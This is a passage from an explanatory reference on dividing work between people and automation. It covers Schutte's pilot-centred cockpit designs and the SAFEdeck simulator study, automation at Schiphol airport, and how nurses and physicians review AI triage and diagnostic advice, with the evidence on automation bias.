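| Holding course falls from 4 to 1 | 4 | Have the pilot hold the course too, for a total of 5 |
| The acceptable range becomes 5 to 8 | 4, too little | Have the pilot watch the engines too, for a total of 7 |

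All the ratings could also be wrong in the same direction. The plan stays within the original range if the true workloads are between 25 per cent lower and 50 per cent higher than the designer thought. So this designer should worry more about boredom than overload, and try the plan on a long, quiet night flight.

The procedure doesn't include a way to set the acceptable range. Schutte takes the idea of a range from the Yerkes–Dodson curve, which supplies no figures for a cockpit, so the range has to be judged, as do the ratings of benefit. More elaborate arithmetic still depends on judgement. Knee and Schryver describe a method by Meister in which designers score each possible design for cost, performance, reliability, safety and other criteria, multiply the scores by weights and add them up, but someone has to choose the weights. Writing the ratings down does let a pilot point to the 2 for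 turns and explain why it should be a 5.

A single total also treats every hour of the flight the same, although turns and altitude changes come close together before landing. For Johnson's report, produced for NASA with Schutte as technical monitor, researchers at the Georgia Institute of Technology simulated descents and approaches using a computer model of a pilot. They compared four divisions of work, from highly automated to mostly manual, on a normal arrival and in scenarios with a late descent, a change of route and an unexpected tailwind. They also varied how the pilot monitored the flight and how many tasks the pilot could handle at once, which made 144 combinations. They measured, among other things, how long the pilot spent at the limit of that capacity, which a total for the flight would hide.

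Their model includes the monitoring a pilot has to do when automation performs a function but the pilot remains responsible for the result. The example leaves this work out. Suppose it adds 0.5 for each fully automatic function. The purpose-based plan automates two functions, so the pilot's total rises from 4 to 5. Comparison allocation automates four, so the total rises from 1 to 3 and just reaches the acceptable range. On these figures, the designer can't reject comparison allocation for giving the pilot too little to do, but can object more strongly that two thirds of the pilot's work would be monitoring, which people do poorly when the automation seldom fails.

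### Treating the plan as a guess

Because the ratings are judgements, a designer has to test the plan they produce. Price and Pulliam reached this conclusion in *The Allocation of Functions in Man-Machine Systems* after looking for a method that worked. Their company had studied recent US defence projects, where regulations required designers to allocate functions as a design step, and found none in which designers had done this systematically for the whole system.

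For nuclear control rooms, Price and Pulliam proposed that designers alternate between guessing and testing. Designers first assign the functions that leave them no choice, such as those in places too dangerous for people or those that need a faster reaction than a person can manage. They divide the rest as well as they can, then check whether operators could do the work assigned to them and whether the job would be acceptable, including whether it is coherent and lets operators feel supported and important. They check by reasoning while the design exists only on paper, and can use mock-ups and prototypes later. If the plan fails a check, they revise it. Price and Pulliam supply aids for each decision but admit that "the actual decisions remain judgmental."

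Price and colleagues also drew up general rules from the literature, which Knee and Schryver reproduce. Under these rules, designers should, among other things, learn from similar technologies, allow for future ones, and document their decisions so that people from other disciplines can follow them. They should also make allocation part of the repeated design cycle, because a change in the equipment can alter what the operator needs to do, and a change in the operator's job can alter what the equipment has to display.

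Schutte's procedure needs the same kind of test. The designer in the example could have pilots fly the plan in a simulator for several hours, then introduce a fault they had never seen. If the pilots don't know where they are when the fault occurs, the plan has failed, even though its total of 4 was acceptable.

Tests can also look for other problems that a division of work can cause. The Georgia Tech researchers reviewed work from engineering, human factors, management and other fields, and identified eight. The questions in the table were written for this reference and apply those eight problems to the plan in which the pilot makes the turns.

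| Possible problem | Question about the plan |
|---|---|
| Workload | Do several turns ever fall due while the pilot is dealing with a fault? |
| Incoherent division | Does the pilot make a turn while the automation controls the descent that goes with it? |
| Responsibility without authority | Does the pilot answer for a course that only the automation can correct? |
| Interruptions | Do reminders arrive while the pilot is talking to a controller? |
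| Automation beyond its limits | Can the automation hold the new course and speed in a strong tailwind? |
| No room to adapt | Can a busy pilot leave a turn to the automation? |
| Unpredictable work | Can the pilot see what is coming, or only react to one reminder after another? |
| Poor mission performance | Does the aircraft still meet its altitude and speed restrictions, and how much fuel does it use? |

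*A Methodology for Allocating Nuclear Power Plant Control Functions* (Pulliam, Price and colleagues, 1983) put the human near the beginning of the process before Schutte did. It listed "Define Role of Man" among the steps to complete before dividing any functions. But designers who follow this method then ask whether automation is mandatory, feasible or preferable, and reconsider the result for "cognitive support" only after that. This support includes what operators need to maintain an adequate mental model of the plant. In a still later step, the designers specify the "residual role of man", a phrase that suggests leftover allocation. Schutte considers the pilot's mental model much earlier, when he decides which functions the pilot should have.

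Price and Pulliam warn that designers build their allocation decisions into hardware and software, and that these decisions may permanently limit the system. By the time a simulator test shows that the pilot has too little to do, the manufacturer may have designed the cockpit around the automation. With unlimited time, the order might not matter, because a plan that began with comparison and left operators ignorant of the plant would fail its test and be revised. The difficulty of making late changes is a good practical argument for Schutte's order, although it assumes that engineers find it easier to remove work from a pilot late in a project than to add it.

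### Moving one function changes the rest

Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra*, object to methods that calculate which tasks should go to people and which to machines. "MABA-MABA" stands for "men are better at, machines are better at". These methods treat people and machines as interchangeable, as if a designer could replace a person with a machine and change nothing else. Dekker and Woods argue that automation transforms the work, and that people then have to adapt their skills and routines. They think the more urgent question is how to make people and machines "get along together".

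Gomez-Beldarrain, Alfrink and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Innovation Practices in Automation-Adopting Organizations*, interviewed nine people who run or oversee automation projects at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport. One described a trial of a self-driving vehicle that drove in snow but stopped at snow piled beside the road, which a human driver would have gone past. The airport concluded that its crews would have to clear the roads more widely, so automating the driving would give more work to people who had nothing to do with driving. A designer comparing the vehicle with a driver would not have thought to consider those crews.

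The objection also applies to Schutte, who still breaks the work into functions and moves them around. In the worked example, the pilot and the automation share the remembering. After a few months of reliable reminders, some pilots would probably stop keeping track of the next turn and wait for the reminder. The pilot's total would fall from 4 to 3, which is still acceptable. But the pilot would no longer be thinking ahead, which was the reason for sharing the function.

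One solution would be for the pilot to enter each turn in advance, and for the automation to alert the pilot only if the entry is missing or wrong. The pilot then has to think about the turn before getting any help. This also follows Fitts and colleagues' old advice that machines should monitor people. But pilots might adapt to this arrangement too, perhaps by entering every turn at the start of the flight, so the airline would have to watch how they used it. Gomez-Beldarrain and colleagues take a similar view of automation in general, that people keep redesigning it while they use it.

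Dekker and Woods are right that a designer can't predict all this from a table of ratings. But their alternative is also incomplete, because a pilot and an autopilot can work well together while the pilot gradually loses track of the flight. The designer still needs to know what the pair should be able to do in an emergency.

### Moving functions during the flight

A division of work that suits a quiet cruise may not suit an emergency. Johnson describes a range of possibilities. At one extreme, everyone must keep the same functions throughout. At the other, any function can pass to any person or machine at any time. In between, designers prepare several divisions of work, and the crew switches to whichever fits the situation.

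A stated purpose helps decide which functions should move to the automation. Suppose an engine fails in the worked example and choosing a diversion airport becomes much harder, raising the workload of that task from 1 to 4 and the pilot's total from 4 to 7. If the automation takes over the turns and all the remembering, the total falls to 4, which leaves the pilot room to talk to the controllers. This is consistent with the plan, because the pilot was making the turns to be ready for a decision like the one that now has to be made.

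Once the pilot has chosen an airport and the workload falls, the pilot should take back the turns. In Schutte's approach, the pilot needs to make the turns to stay aware of the flight. If each function instead went to whichever performed it better at the time, the autopilot might never hand the turns back, because it would still make them more accurately.

Each transfer can also go wrong. A pilot who wrongly believes the automation will make the next turn may fly past it. Handing over a function also takes attention, so an overloaded pilot may not do it. A few prepared arrangements, with a clear display of who is doing what, therefore seem safer than a free exchange of functions. The automation could offer to take the turns when the pilot falls behind, and keep giving reminders until the pilot confirms the transfer.

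### The cost of giving people a machine's work

The most obvious objection to Schutte's plan is that the pilot will fly the turns less well than the autopilot would. In *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?* (Cummings, 2014), the engineer Missy Cummings points out that automation easily outperforms people at keeping an aircraft on its heading, altitude and airspeed, because people get tired, lose concentration and need about half a second to react. She writes that automation should arguably replace people in highly practised tasks like these, provided the sensors are reliable and there is little uncertainty.

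She and Schutte both assign holding a course to the automation, but they disagree about the turns. Schutte accepts some loss of precision in return for a pilot who knows what is going on, and relies on reminders to prevent the worst mistakes.

An airline would have to find real figures to judge whether this is worth the cost. Suppose, with invented figures again, that turns made by pilots waste $20 of fuel per flight and that an accident costs $500 million. The plan would pay for itself if it prevented one accident in every 25 million flights, after subtracting any accidents that the pilots' turns caused. The plan would therefore need to improve safety only slightly, but a simulator study with a few dozen pilots could not detect an improvement that small. The airline would have to rely on indirect evidence, such as whether pilots who make the turns diagnose faults sooner.

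US Airways Flight 1549 in 2009 shows how human judgment and automated control can work together. After the aircraft lost engine power, the captain judged that he couldn't safely reach an airport and decided to land on the Hudson River. By Cummings's account, the flight computers trimmed the aircraft, calculated the ideal gliding speed and adjusted the nose angle, which pilots find difficult to maintain. The landing would have been harder if the aircraft had been designed for the pilot to do everything in an emergency.

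Cummings raises another difficulty for an exception handler. People become experts by using their knowledge in very different and uncertain conditions, so a pilot who has flown thousands of hours without a system failure is less expert than one who has dealt with many failures in the same time. Making routine turns may keep a pilot aware of the flight, but it gives little practice at solving unfamiliar problems. A designer following Schutte's procedure should account for this practice when listing what the human needs. If no function in normal flight provides it, the airline has to do so through training.

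Schutte, Goodrich and Williams say their later cockpit concept, SAFEdeck, gives pilots a more active part in normal flying "without adversely increasing workload". That claim depends on the details of the cockpit.

### Designing the job before the screen

The same questions arise when a company introduces AI into office work. In *Augmented Cognition Requires a Psychologically Sound Human Role*, Zinsli, Kalt and colleagues (2026) propose a method for deciding what the human's job is before anyone designs the interface. They developed it for AI4REALNET, a European research project on AI for electricity grids, railways and air traffic management.

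They start with the problem that an AI system's mistakes become harder to notice as the system improves. As language models get stronger, the things they make up go from obviously wrong to plausible. Employers still expect people to catch these mistakes, even though those people, like Bainbridge's operators, can't check how the system reached its result. In their view, no screen design can make up for giving someone an impossible job.

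The method has three steps. First, a team of experts in the work, human factors and AI studies how people currently do the task, preferably by watching and interviewing them, because the official description may be wrong. Second, the team lists what AI could do in each part of the task, distinguishing between AI that supports the person and AI that replaces them. It describes how each option would change the person's job and revises the options until the job is psychologically sound. Third, the team designs how the person and the AI will exchange information.

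The team judges the job by rating it low, medium or high on criteria such as knowledge and learning. Knowledge is high if the person continually uses the expertise that the work requires, and low if they rarely do. Learning is high if the person gains experience, reflects on it and can try out improvements in practice, and low if they get too little experience to learn from. These ratings are also judgements, but the team can debate them using the written descriptions of each level.

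Zinsli and colleagues illustrate the method with a fictitious company that installs heating and ventilation systems. Its employees spend a lot of time preparing quotations and have too many old ones to use. In one option, AI analyses the data on the building and past projects and writes the requirements for the new system, and an employee reviews them. This option does badly on knowledge, because employees who no longer analyse the data may lose the understanding they need to check the requirements. They may also not learn what they need to plan the system itself.

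For planning, the employee thinks of possible systems and reasons why each might perform well or badly. The AI then supplies evidence for and against those ideas, and the employee chooses. This does well on both criteria, because the employee has to think before seeing the AI's contribution. In the final design, the AI helps with planning but not with analysing the data.

That result takes a lot of time for a company that originally complained it lacked the time to use its old quotations. A quicker solution may still protect the employee's knowledge. For example, the AI could find the five most similar past projects and leave the employee to work out what they mean for the new one. The team would then have to check whether employees really read all five or just copied the first. The method allows for such revisions, and the researchers are still developing and evaluating it.

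Their approach resembles Schutte's in giving people work that a machine might do faster, and in changing the plan until the person's job makes sense. *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures* similarly calls for functions that combine into a "psychologically sensible role". But a sensible role can still lack a purpose. The heating engineer could have varied and instructive work even if the company did not know what would go wrong without an engineer. If the purpose is to catch unsafe designs, the engineer needs the authority to stop a quotation, and the ratings for knowledge and learning would not show that this authority was missing.

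Schutte's procedure has the opposite weakness. He wants to prevent skill loss, but his steps don't include a separate check on whether the next generation of pilots will learn the job. A designer could combine the two approaches by stating the purpose first and then adding knowledge and learning to the list of what the human needs.

### Leaving the human until last

Schiphol's innovation department works in roughly the reverse order. Since 2020, the airport has pursued a plan to make all its operations around the aircraft autonomous by 2050. According to Gomez-Beldarrain and colleagues, the department first tests whether a technology works on site, often as a direct replacement for a manual job. It waits until after these tests to write a "concept of operation", which sets out the workers' roles and who is responsible when something goes wrong.

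One of the nine practitioners gave a sensible reason for waiting: working out these details takes many experts, whose effort would be wasted if the technology turned out to be unsuitable. Others thought the department considered how the work would be done "too late in the game". Two noted that automation sometimes failed to solve the original problem, and that reorganising the existing work might have been simpler.

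The practitioners also differed on whether anyone would be needed afterwards. The airport had trained 26 employees to use a self-driving wheelchair and to reset it after a malfunction. Another practitioner thought a fallback might be necessary only if the technology was not proven enough. The study covers one department at one airport, and one of the researchers works alongside that department, so it doesn't show how common these differences are.

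The airport could state the purpose first and settle the details later. An invented example for the wheelchair is "If the chair stops, a member of staff reaches the passenger within two minutes and can move the chair by hand." People who know the terminal could discuss that in an afternoon, long before deciding which staff would do it or how to train them.

It would also affect what the airport buys. The department chooses suppliers by publishing minimum requirements and inviting bids. If staff are to move a stopped chair by hand, it needs a way to release its brakes and a way to show them why it stopped. If the department decides what staff will do only after the trial, it may have spent months testing a chair with neither feature.

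## Have cockpits designed around the pilot's purpose worked better?

Researchers at NASA's Langley Research Center in Virginia spent more than a decade designing cockpits that give the pilot some work an autopilot could do more accurately. In one experiment, they compared a simplified version with other cockpits on a desktop simulator. Pilots preferred it and found it less demanding than flying by hand. Those using it also noticed an automation failure sooner than pilots with a fully automatic system. The researchers didn't test whether they would handle an emergency better.

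### Complemation and the Naturalistic Flight Deck

In 1999, Schutte named the idea behind these cockpits "complemation", short for complementary automation. Once the designer has stated the pilot's purpose, the automation has to support it and make up for human weaknesses such as forgetting. Schutte starts with the human because people are harder to redesign than machines. An engineer can give an autopilot more memory, but an airline can only train its pilots, and training has limits.

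In *The Naturalistic Flight Deck System*, Schutte, Goodrich and colleagues (2007) applied complemation to the design of a cockpit for small single-pilot aircraft, such as air taxis. In their design, the pilot directs the mission, works out what to do when something goes wrong, and takes over from automation that fails. They thought handling the unexpected was perhaps the pilot's most important task.

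The pilot starts each major change of speed or direction. The automation holds the aircraft steady between changes, gives reminders, and helps the pilot recover from a missed change. Schutte's later procedure divides the work in much the same way.

The researchers expected this work to keep the pilot informed, and they saw a precedent in ocean flights. Pilots on those flights report their position at regular intervals because controllers can't see them on radar, and making the report also updates the pilot's own picture of the flight. The researchers thought this worked because controllers needed the reports. Pilots might have treated the reports as busy work if their only purpose had been to keep pilots alert.

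The web page *Complemation*, from a laboratory at Texas A&M University, uses Schutte's word for a different proposal, which is to use signals from the brain and body to prevent lapses of attention. NASA's researchers had considered automation that adjusts to the pilot's state in this way, but preferred a fixed division of work because pilots might not know what to expect if the automation kept changing.

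The haptic (touch-based) flight control system is modelled on a well-trained horse, which can avoid obstacles without knowing where its rider wants to go. The pilot can give the aircraft a "loose rein", letting it follow part of a route or land by itself, or a "tight rein" to steer more directly. When the automation steers, it moves the pilot's stick, so a pilot holding the stick can feel what the automation is doing and push against it.

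The pilot plans the route on a separate device that can never move the aircraft. In an ordinary airliner, a new entry in the flight management computer may change the flight path, depending on what is controlling the aircraft at the time.

### How SAFEdeck works

Schutte, Goodrich and Williams described a later version of the design in *Synergistic Allocation of Flight Expertise on the Flight Deck (SAFEdeck)* in 2016. They wanted to replace the three ways airline pilots now command an aircraft: moving the stick and throttle, setting a heading or altitude with knobs on the autopilot panel, and typing a route into the flight management computer. Several of these can control the aircraft in combination, which helps explain why pilots of automated aircraft ask "What's it doing now?"

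In SAFEdeck, the stick and throttle are the only way to make the aircraft move. The knob panel remains, but it only sets a target for the pilot to fly towards.

The automation can fly a segment of the route, such as an airway, a climb or an approach. To start a segment, the pilot lines the aircraft up with it, selects the segment and pulls a trigger on the stick. The automation then keeps the aircraft on that segment. A first prompt comes as the segment nears its end, giving the pilot time to finish any other work, and a second comes when it is time to change segments. The pilot presses a button to take control, flies the transition, lines up with the next segment and pulls the trigger again.

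The stick can also help with smaller changes. If the pilot wants to climb without leaving an airway, pulling the stick straight back brings it into a virtual slot, where motors resist any sideways movement. The slot follows the path the pilot's hand would have to take without help, so if the help fails, the pilot goes on making the same movements.

Schutte and colleagues explain the division of work with an imaginary car. A van breaks down in front of it, and the car's automation mistakes the van for a traffic queue and waits. The driver sees what has happened, takes control and goes around, while the automation watches for oncoming cars. Then the driver lets the automation resume driving. On the motorway, the driver has to take each exit by hand, partly because someone who had done nothing for hours might not notice the van.

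The automation doesn't hand over control unless asked, as Schutte's procedure recommends. The designers make an exception for failures, and that exception is large because it could cover a case like Air France 447.

A pilot who ignores the prompts gets increasingly urgent warnings. If the plan includes a next airway, the automation eventually makes the transition itself, but the pilot then has to do something substantial to silence the warning. The designers didn't want pilots to learn to leave every turn to the automation. Without a plan, the automation picks a published route that continues from that point, or holds heading and altitude if no such route exists.

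If the pilot doesn't respond at the next planned transition either, the automation takes control. It sends an emergency signal, alerts controllers and nearby aircraft, finds the nearest acceptable airport and lands there. It might first descend to where the pilot can breathe, in case lack of oxygen is the problem. The pilot must be able to override all this, and the designers suggest that controllers might also have to agree to it.

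Most of these features give the pilot something that an exception handler needs:

| Feature | What it does for the purpose |
|---|---|
| One stick and throttle | The pilot knows what is controlling the aircraft, and uses familiar movements in an emergency |
| Pilot flies the transitions | The pilot keeps track of the flight and practises flying by hand |
| Automation holds each segment | The pilot has attention left for weather, fuel and decisions |
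| Prompts | A busy pilot is less likely to miss a change |
| No unasked handover | The pilot has time to understand a problem before taking control |
| Automatic landing | The passengers have some protection if the pilot can't serve the purpose at all |

The automatic landing raises the question of why the aircraft needs a pilot. Schutte would answer that designers can plan for an unconscious pilot, but they need a conscious one for events they haven't planned for. That answer is consistent, though each improvement in the automatic landing leaves fewer such events. In *Haptic-Multimodal Flight Control System Update*, Goodrich, Schutte and Williams would treat every automatic landing as an emergency, which would discourage pilots from using it for convenience.

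### Testing it with pilots

The first study that Goodrich and colleagues describe tested whether pilots could use the controls in turbulence. To join a route, a pilot has to point the aircraft at it, and the researchers worried that turbulence would make this impractical. Five pilots tried the controls in a moving simulator. They generally found the controls easy to use, with slightly more work in turbulence, and all five rated them easy or very easy to learn. The pilots didn't fly a conventional system for comparison.

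*Naturalistic Flight Deck* (Schutte, 2012) calls the main study the Awareness and Engagement Experiment. It involved 24 private pilots with 50 to 300 hours of flying. Some accounts describe them as instrument-rated, meaning qualified to fly in cloud, but according to the detailed description of the method, they were not.

Schutte, Goodrich and Williams, in *Towards an Improved Pilot-Vehicle Interface for Highly Automated Aircraft*, describe how it worked. Over two days, each pilot planned and flew four routes around a fictitious island with seven airports. Each used three kinds of control, one of them twice:

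- With manual control, the pilot steered throughout.
- With segment-based control, the pilot flew each transition and the automation held the aircraft on the straight segments.
- With full automation, the aircraft followed the entire plan while the pilot monitored it and entered any changes.

During the flights, pilots had to change route, fly parallel to the planned course and switch runways. They also had to add two-digit numbers and watch for dots outside the window. From time to time, the researchers blanked the screens and asked the pilots about the flight and the other tasks. On one flight, they secretly switched off the automation.

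Segment-based control did better on each of these measures, but some of the differences could easily be chance:

| Measure | Segment-based | Compared with | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time to notice the failure | 26.4 seconds | Full automation: 117.0 seconds | Yes |
| Pilots' rating of their awareness of progress | 16.9 | Full automation: 15.3 | Yes |
| Correct answers about the flight | 149 of 224 | Full automation: 138 of 224 | No |
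| Mental demand, out of 20 | 12.5 | Manual: 16.6 | Yes |
| Effort, out of 20 | 12.5 | Manual: 15.6 | Yes |
| Accuracy in spotting dots | 81.4% | Manual: 75.5% | No |
| Sums answered per minute | 4.3 | Manual: 3.4 | No |

For flying without the extra tasks, 15 pilots preferred segment-based control, six preferred full automation and three preferred manual control. With the extra tasks, 16 preferred segment-based control, seven preferred full automation and one preferred manual control. These preferences are evidence against the fear that pilots would see more hand-flying as a step backwards, though pilots may like a system that doesn't make them safer.

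For an exception handler, the time taken to notice the failure matters most, but the two groups faced different symptoms. With full automation, the failure left the aircraft circling, and the pilot had to notice that a turn had gone on too long. With segment-based control, the pilot finished a turn, pulled the trigger and found that the automation wouldn't engage, which is easier to notice because the pilot had just tried to engage it.

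This is partly a real advantage of the design, because regular use of the automation reveals some failures quickly. But the result doesn't show that pilots were more alert in general. A fairer test would also make the automation drift off course halfway along a straight segment, when neither group had reason to touch the controls.

The figures are also less certain than they look. Each group apparently had only eight pilots. Pilots using segment-based control had similar times, but times with full automation varied so much that at least one pilot must have taken more than three minutes. The published test assumes that times vary about equally in both groups. Without that assumption, the published figures imply that a gap this large would occur by chance about 6 per cent of the time, just above the usual 5 per cent limit.

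The rating for awareness of progress only just passed the same limit, and pilots' ratings of their awareness of position and heading did not differ significantly. The researchers made nearly 20 comparisons, so one might well have passed by chance. The reductions in mental demand and effort are much more convincing, but they are relative to manual flying, which airlines gave up long ago.

Pilots rated full automation as the least work and manual control as the most. Goodrich and colleagues call the workload in between a "Goldilocks" spot, neither too much nor too little. The experiment shows that this workload was intermediate, but not that it was the best one for handling problems.

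### One experiment under several names

The 2016 SAFEdeck paper ends with results from 24 pilots who flew four flights each with three kinds of control. These are the same results as in the 2012 report, which Schutte and colleagues cite, so they don't add a second experiment. The paper calls the participants "high-time" pilots, although they had at most 300 hours. It also states that even the non-significant results favoured SAFEdeck over both alternatives, but the pilots had rated full automation as less work.

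The version the pilots flew lacked much of what makes SAFEdeck distinctive. It had no throttle, because the simulator controlled the speed in every condition. The automation released control at the end of each segment, whereas SAFEdeck would keep flying until the pilot took over. Pilots received the same warnings of coming turns in all three conditions, so the experiment can't show how much those warnings helped. No condition combined a stick, an autopilot panel and a flight management computer, so the experiment also didn't test the benefit of replacing three controls with one.

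Private pilots were a sensible choice for the small personal aircraft that Goodrich and colleagues had in mind, but the results are harder to apply to airlines. An airline pilot with 10,000 hours might notice a circling aircraft much sooner, which would shrink the advantage of segment-based control. Years of reliable automation might instead have made that pilot slower to notice, which would increase the advantage. The simulator flights lasted an hour or two, too short to show whether regular hand-flying preserves skills over a career.

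Noticing a failure is also only the first part of an exception handler's job. The pilots didn't have to diagnose an unfamiliar fault or decide where to land a damaged aircraft. If flying the transitions gives people a better understanding of the flight, it should help most with those tasks.

The experiment also did not compare methods of allocating functions. Its fully automatic condition resembles what designers might produce by comparing the pilot with the machine, but the researchers built it to represent modern aircraft. To test Schutte's method, two teams could design cockpits for the same aircraft, one starting from the pilot's purpose and the other from that comparison. Experienced pilots would then fly both cockpits for several quiet hours before meeting a fault that neither team had planned for.

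### Later tests and use in service

In 2012, Schutte planned to compare the haptic controls with the usual combination of stick, autopilot panel and flight management computer. He planned one comparison with 12 people and another in a more realistic simulator. NASA doesn't appear to have published results from either. The thesis *Automotive-Inspired Inceptors and Control Laws Designed for Simplified Piloted Flight* dates NASA's work on the horse-inspired controls to 2003–2012.

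Schutte and colleagues also wanted to test what happens when the prompts fail. SAFEdeck relies on the pilot to make each transition, and they recognised that a pilot forgetting to do so could be its "Achilles Heel". If pilots come to depend on the prompts, a silent failure of the alerting system could be worse than a failure in a cockpit where the automation makes the turns.

The complete design doesn't appear to have entered service. In 2016, the researchers still listed fully implementing it as a next step, followed by usability studies with pilots and non-pilots. They said it needed no new technology. But manufacturers would have to satisfy regulators, and Schutte and colleagues had warned in 2007 that the automation would need to be more reliable than existing autopilots. They also expected some legal liability to pass from pilots to manufacturers and governments, which gives manufacturers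 a reason to hesitate.

Some similar features are in service. Garmin's Autoland, which US regulators first approved on a small aircraft in 2020, chooses an airport and lands there if the pilot stops responding or a passenger presses a button. Gulfstream's G500 business jet has force-feedback sidesticks that let each pilot feel the other's movements. But pilots of these aircraft can still let the automation fly an entire programmed route, so their experience won't show whether flying the transitions themselves would prepare them better for an emergency.

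## Which functions follow when the purpose is to check an AI's decisions or answer for them?

Schutte's cockpits give pilots work that keeps them ready for an emergency. Many people who work with AI instead review its recommendations one by one and approve or reject each. What they need to do depends on why their employer wants a person there.

Hospital triage, the sorting of patients by how soon they need treatment, is an example. *Psychological safety and perceived risk are associated with emergency nurses' intention* describes a system in nine emergency departments in Shanghai that reads a patient's vital signs and complaint and recommends one of four levels of urgency to a nurse. In a simpler, invented version, the AI recommends either "urgent" or "can wait", and a nurse has to click "approve" before the recommendation takes effect.

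Crootof and colleagues list nine reasons for including a human, and four of them could explain why the nurse is there. The hospital may want the nurse to correct the AI's mistakes, answer for the decision, justify it to the patient, or slow the process down.

### Correcting the AI's mistakes

To correct the AI, the nurse needs evidence that doesn't come from the AI. A nurse who only reads the same record may well do worse than the software. A 2026 study by Brodeur and colleagues, reported by the medical reference service epocrates, compared an AI model with physicians on 76 emergency cases, using text alone. At triage, the model's diagnoses were right or nearly right in 67.1 per cent of cases, against 50.0 to 55.3 per cent for the physicians. The study tested diagnosis and not urgency, but it suggests that the nurse's advantage is in noticing what the record leaves out, such as that a patient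 looks grey and can't finish a sentence.

However, a nurse who has met the patient may not add anything to a model's prediction. In a 2025 study by Nover and colleagues, triage nurses predicted which patients the hospital would admit. They were right 81.6 per cent of the time, compared with 85.4 per cent for a machine learning model. Combining the nurses' predictions with the model's did no better than the model alone.

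Baum and Laux suggest testing independence by asking whether the person could have formed the same judgement without the system. A nurse who has used the AI for years may have learned to see patients the way it classifies them, and may lack an independent view even when overruling it. The hospital could therefore have the nurse examine the patient and record a level of urgency before the screen shows the AI's. This takes time, and triage nurses in China have three to five minutes to gather the information and classify a patient, according to *Perceptions and attitudes of emergency department nurses toward artificial intelligence applications*. If a hospital buys the AI to cut this to one minute, the nurse can no longer do much to correct the AI's classifications.

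The nurse must also be better than chance at telling wrong recommendations from right ones, and with a good AI even that isn't enough. Suppose, with invented figures, that a nurse corrects 60 per cent of the wrong recommendations and mistakenly overturns 5 per cent of the right ones:

| Per 1,000 patients | Weaker AI | Better AI |
|---|---|---|
| Right before review | 900 | 950 |
| Wrong recommendations corrected | 60 | 30 |
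| Right recommendations overturned | 45 | 48 |
| **Right after review** | **915** | **932** |

Review by the same nurse raises accuracy with the weaker AI and lowers it with the better one. Suppose a proportion *a* of the AI's recommendations are right, and the nurse corrects a proportion *c* of the wrong ones and overturns a proportion *f* of the right ones. Review raises accuracy only if *c*(1 − *a*) is greater than *f* × *a*. If the AI is right 90 per cent of the time, the nurse must be more than 9 times as likely to correct a wrong recommendation as to overturn a right one. This threshold rises to 19 times at 95 per cent and 99 times at 99 per cent.

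But a hospital may care about some mistakes much more than others. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 patients are emergencies, and the better AI wrongly classifies 20 of them as able to wait and 30 other patients as urgent. If the nurse can only move patients up, review catches 12 of the 20 missed emergencies but wrongly moves up about 44 of the 870 patients correctly told to wait. Overall accuracy falls, yet a hospital that put the nurse there to catch missed emergencies might accept the 44 unnecessary urgent appointments. It would then have no reason to let the nurse move patients down.

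### Which cases the nurse sees

A nurse can't correct an AI's recommendation without seeing it. *Agentic AI for Clinical Urgency Mapping and Queue Optimization* (2026) reports a simulated test in which an AI gave 24.6 per cent of 248 patients a lower urgency rating than the dataset's, mostly Low instead of Medium. The paper recommends that a senior nurse confirm every case the AI rates Critical or High. Under that rule, the nurse would not review a patient whom the AI had wrongly rated Medium.

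The one Critical case the AI missed was of this kind, but the complaint was itching and discharge, so the dataset may have mislabeled it. The designers also want regular audits of the results and an alert when a patient has waited too long. The alert might catch a missed emergency in time to help that patient, while an audit could only help later patients.

*Beyond accuracy* (2026), a paper on checking AI in public services, also makes the general point that however competent reviewers are, oversight depends partly on which outputs reach them.

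Which cases the AI should send to a person depends on how it tends to fail. Jia, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test*, cite a benchmark in which ChatGPT Health, a consumer product, underrated the urgency of 51.6 per cent of true emergencies. A nurse checking an AI like that should see the patients it tells to wait. If an AI errs towards caution, as OpenEvidence does according to the paper's title, the nurse would be more useful checking the patients it rates urgent, so that false alarms don't fill the treatment rooms.

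### Do people catch wrong advice?

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in which 44 physicians in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three of the cases. All the physicians had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Those with sound advice averaged 84.9 per cent, and those with flawed advice averaged 73.3 per cent. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points.

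Those averages cover all six cases. If the errors did no harm on the other three, the loss on the flawed cases was about twice the average. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70 per cent of the physicians consulted the AI, so the loss was probably larger still for those who read the bad advice. But no group worked without AI, so the trial doesn't show whether the physicians would have done better alone.

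Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a remedy in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Seventy-two physicians with AI training assessed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors planted in three. One group also saw the model's accuracy on benchmarks and, for each case, a traffic light and a numerical rating based on three AI models from different families. That group scored 7.6 points higher (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

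The traffic light worked as a second opinion, though it came from other AI models and not from a patient. It would help less with a mistake that all the models share, and a test with planted errors can't measure how common such mistakes are.

Designers often want a person to handle the cases an AI is unsure about. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions an AI was unsure about, 46 of which it had answered correctly. People adopted its suggestion 77 per cent of the time when it was right and 61 per cent of the time when it was wrong. When they rejected a wrong suggestion, they found the correct answer only 28.9 per cent of the time. Someone who rejected suggestions at these rates in the nurse's two-way choice would improve on the AI's answers only if fewer than about 63 per cent of them were right.

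People using a good system can also do worse than the system alone. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 physicians written cases. Those with access to an AI model had a median score of 76 per cent, and those with only the usual resources had 74 per cent. The model alone scored 16 points more than the physicians without it. The physicians with access used the model as they liked and nobody asked them to review its answers, so the trial mostly shows that people may gain little from good advice they are free to ignore.

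Reviewers of court papers did much better. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an AI tool for checking requests for default judgments, which courts can grant when a defendant doesn't respond. People working without the tool were less accurate than the AI on every legal requirement they checked. When they used it, they caught most of the AI's mistakes and did better than the AI alone on most requirements. They accepted some wrong recommendations on points they would have got right unaided, but gained more from the correct ones. Perhaps it helped that they checked one requirement at a time against something definite.

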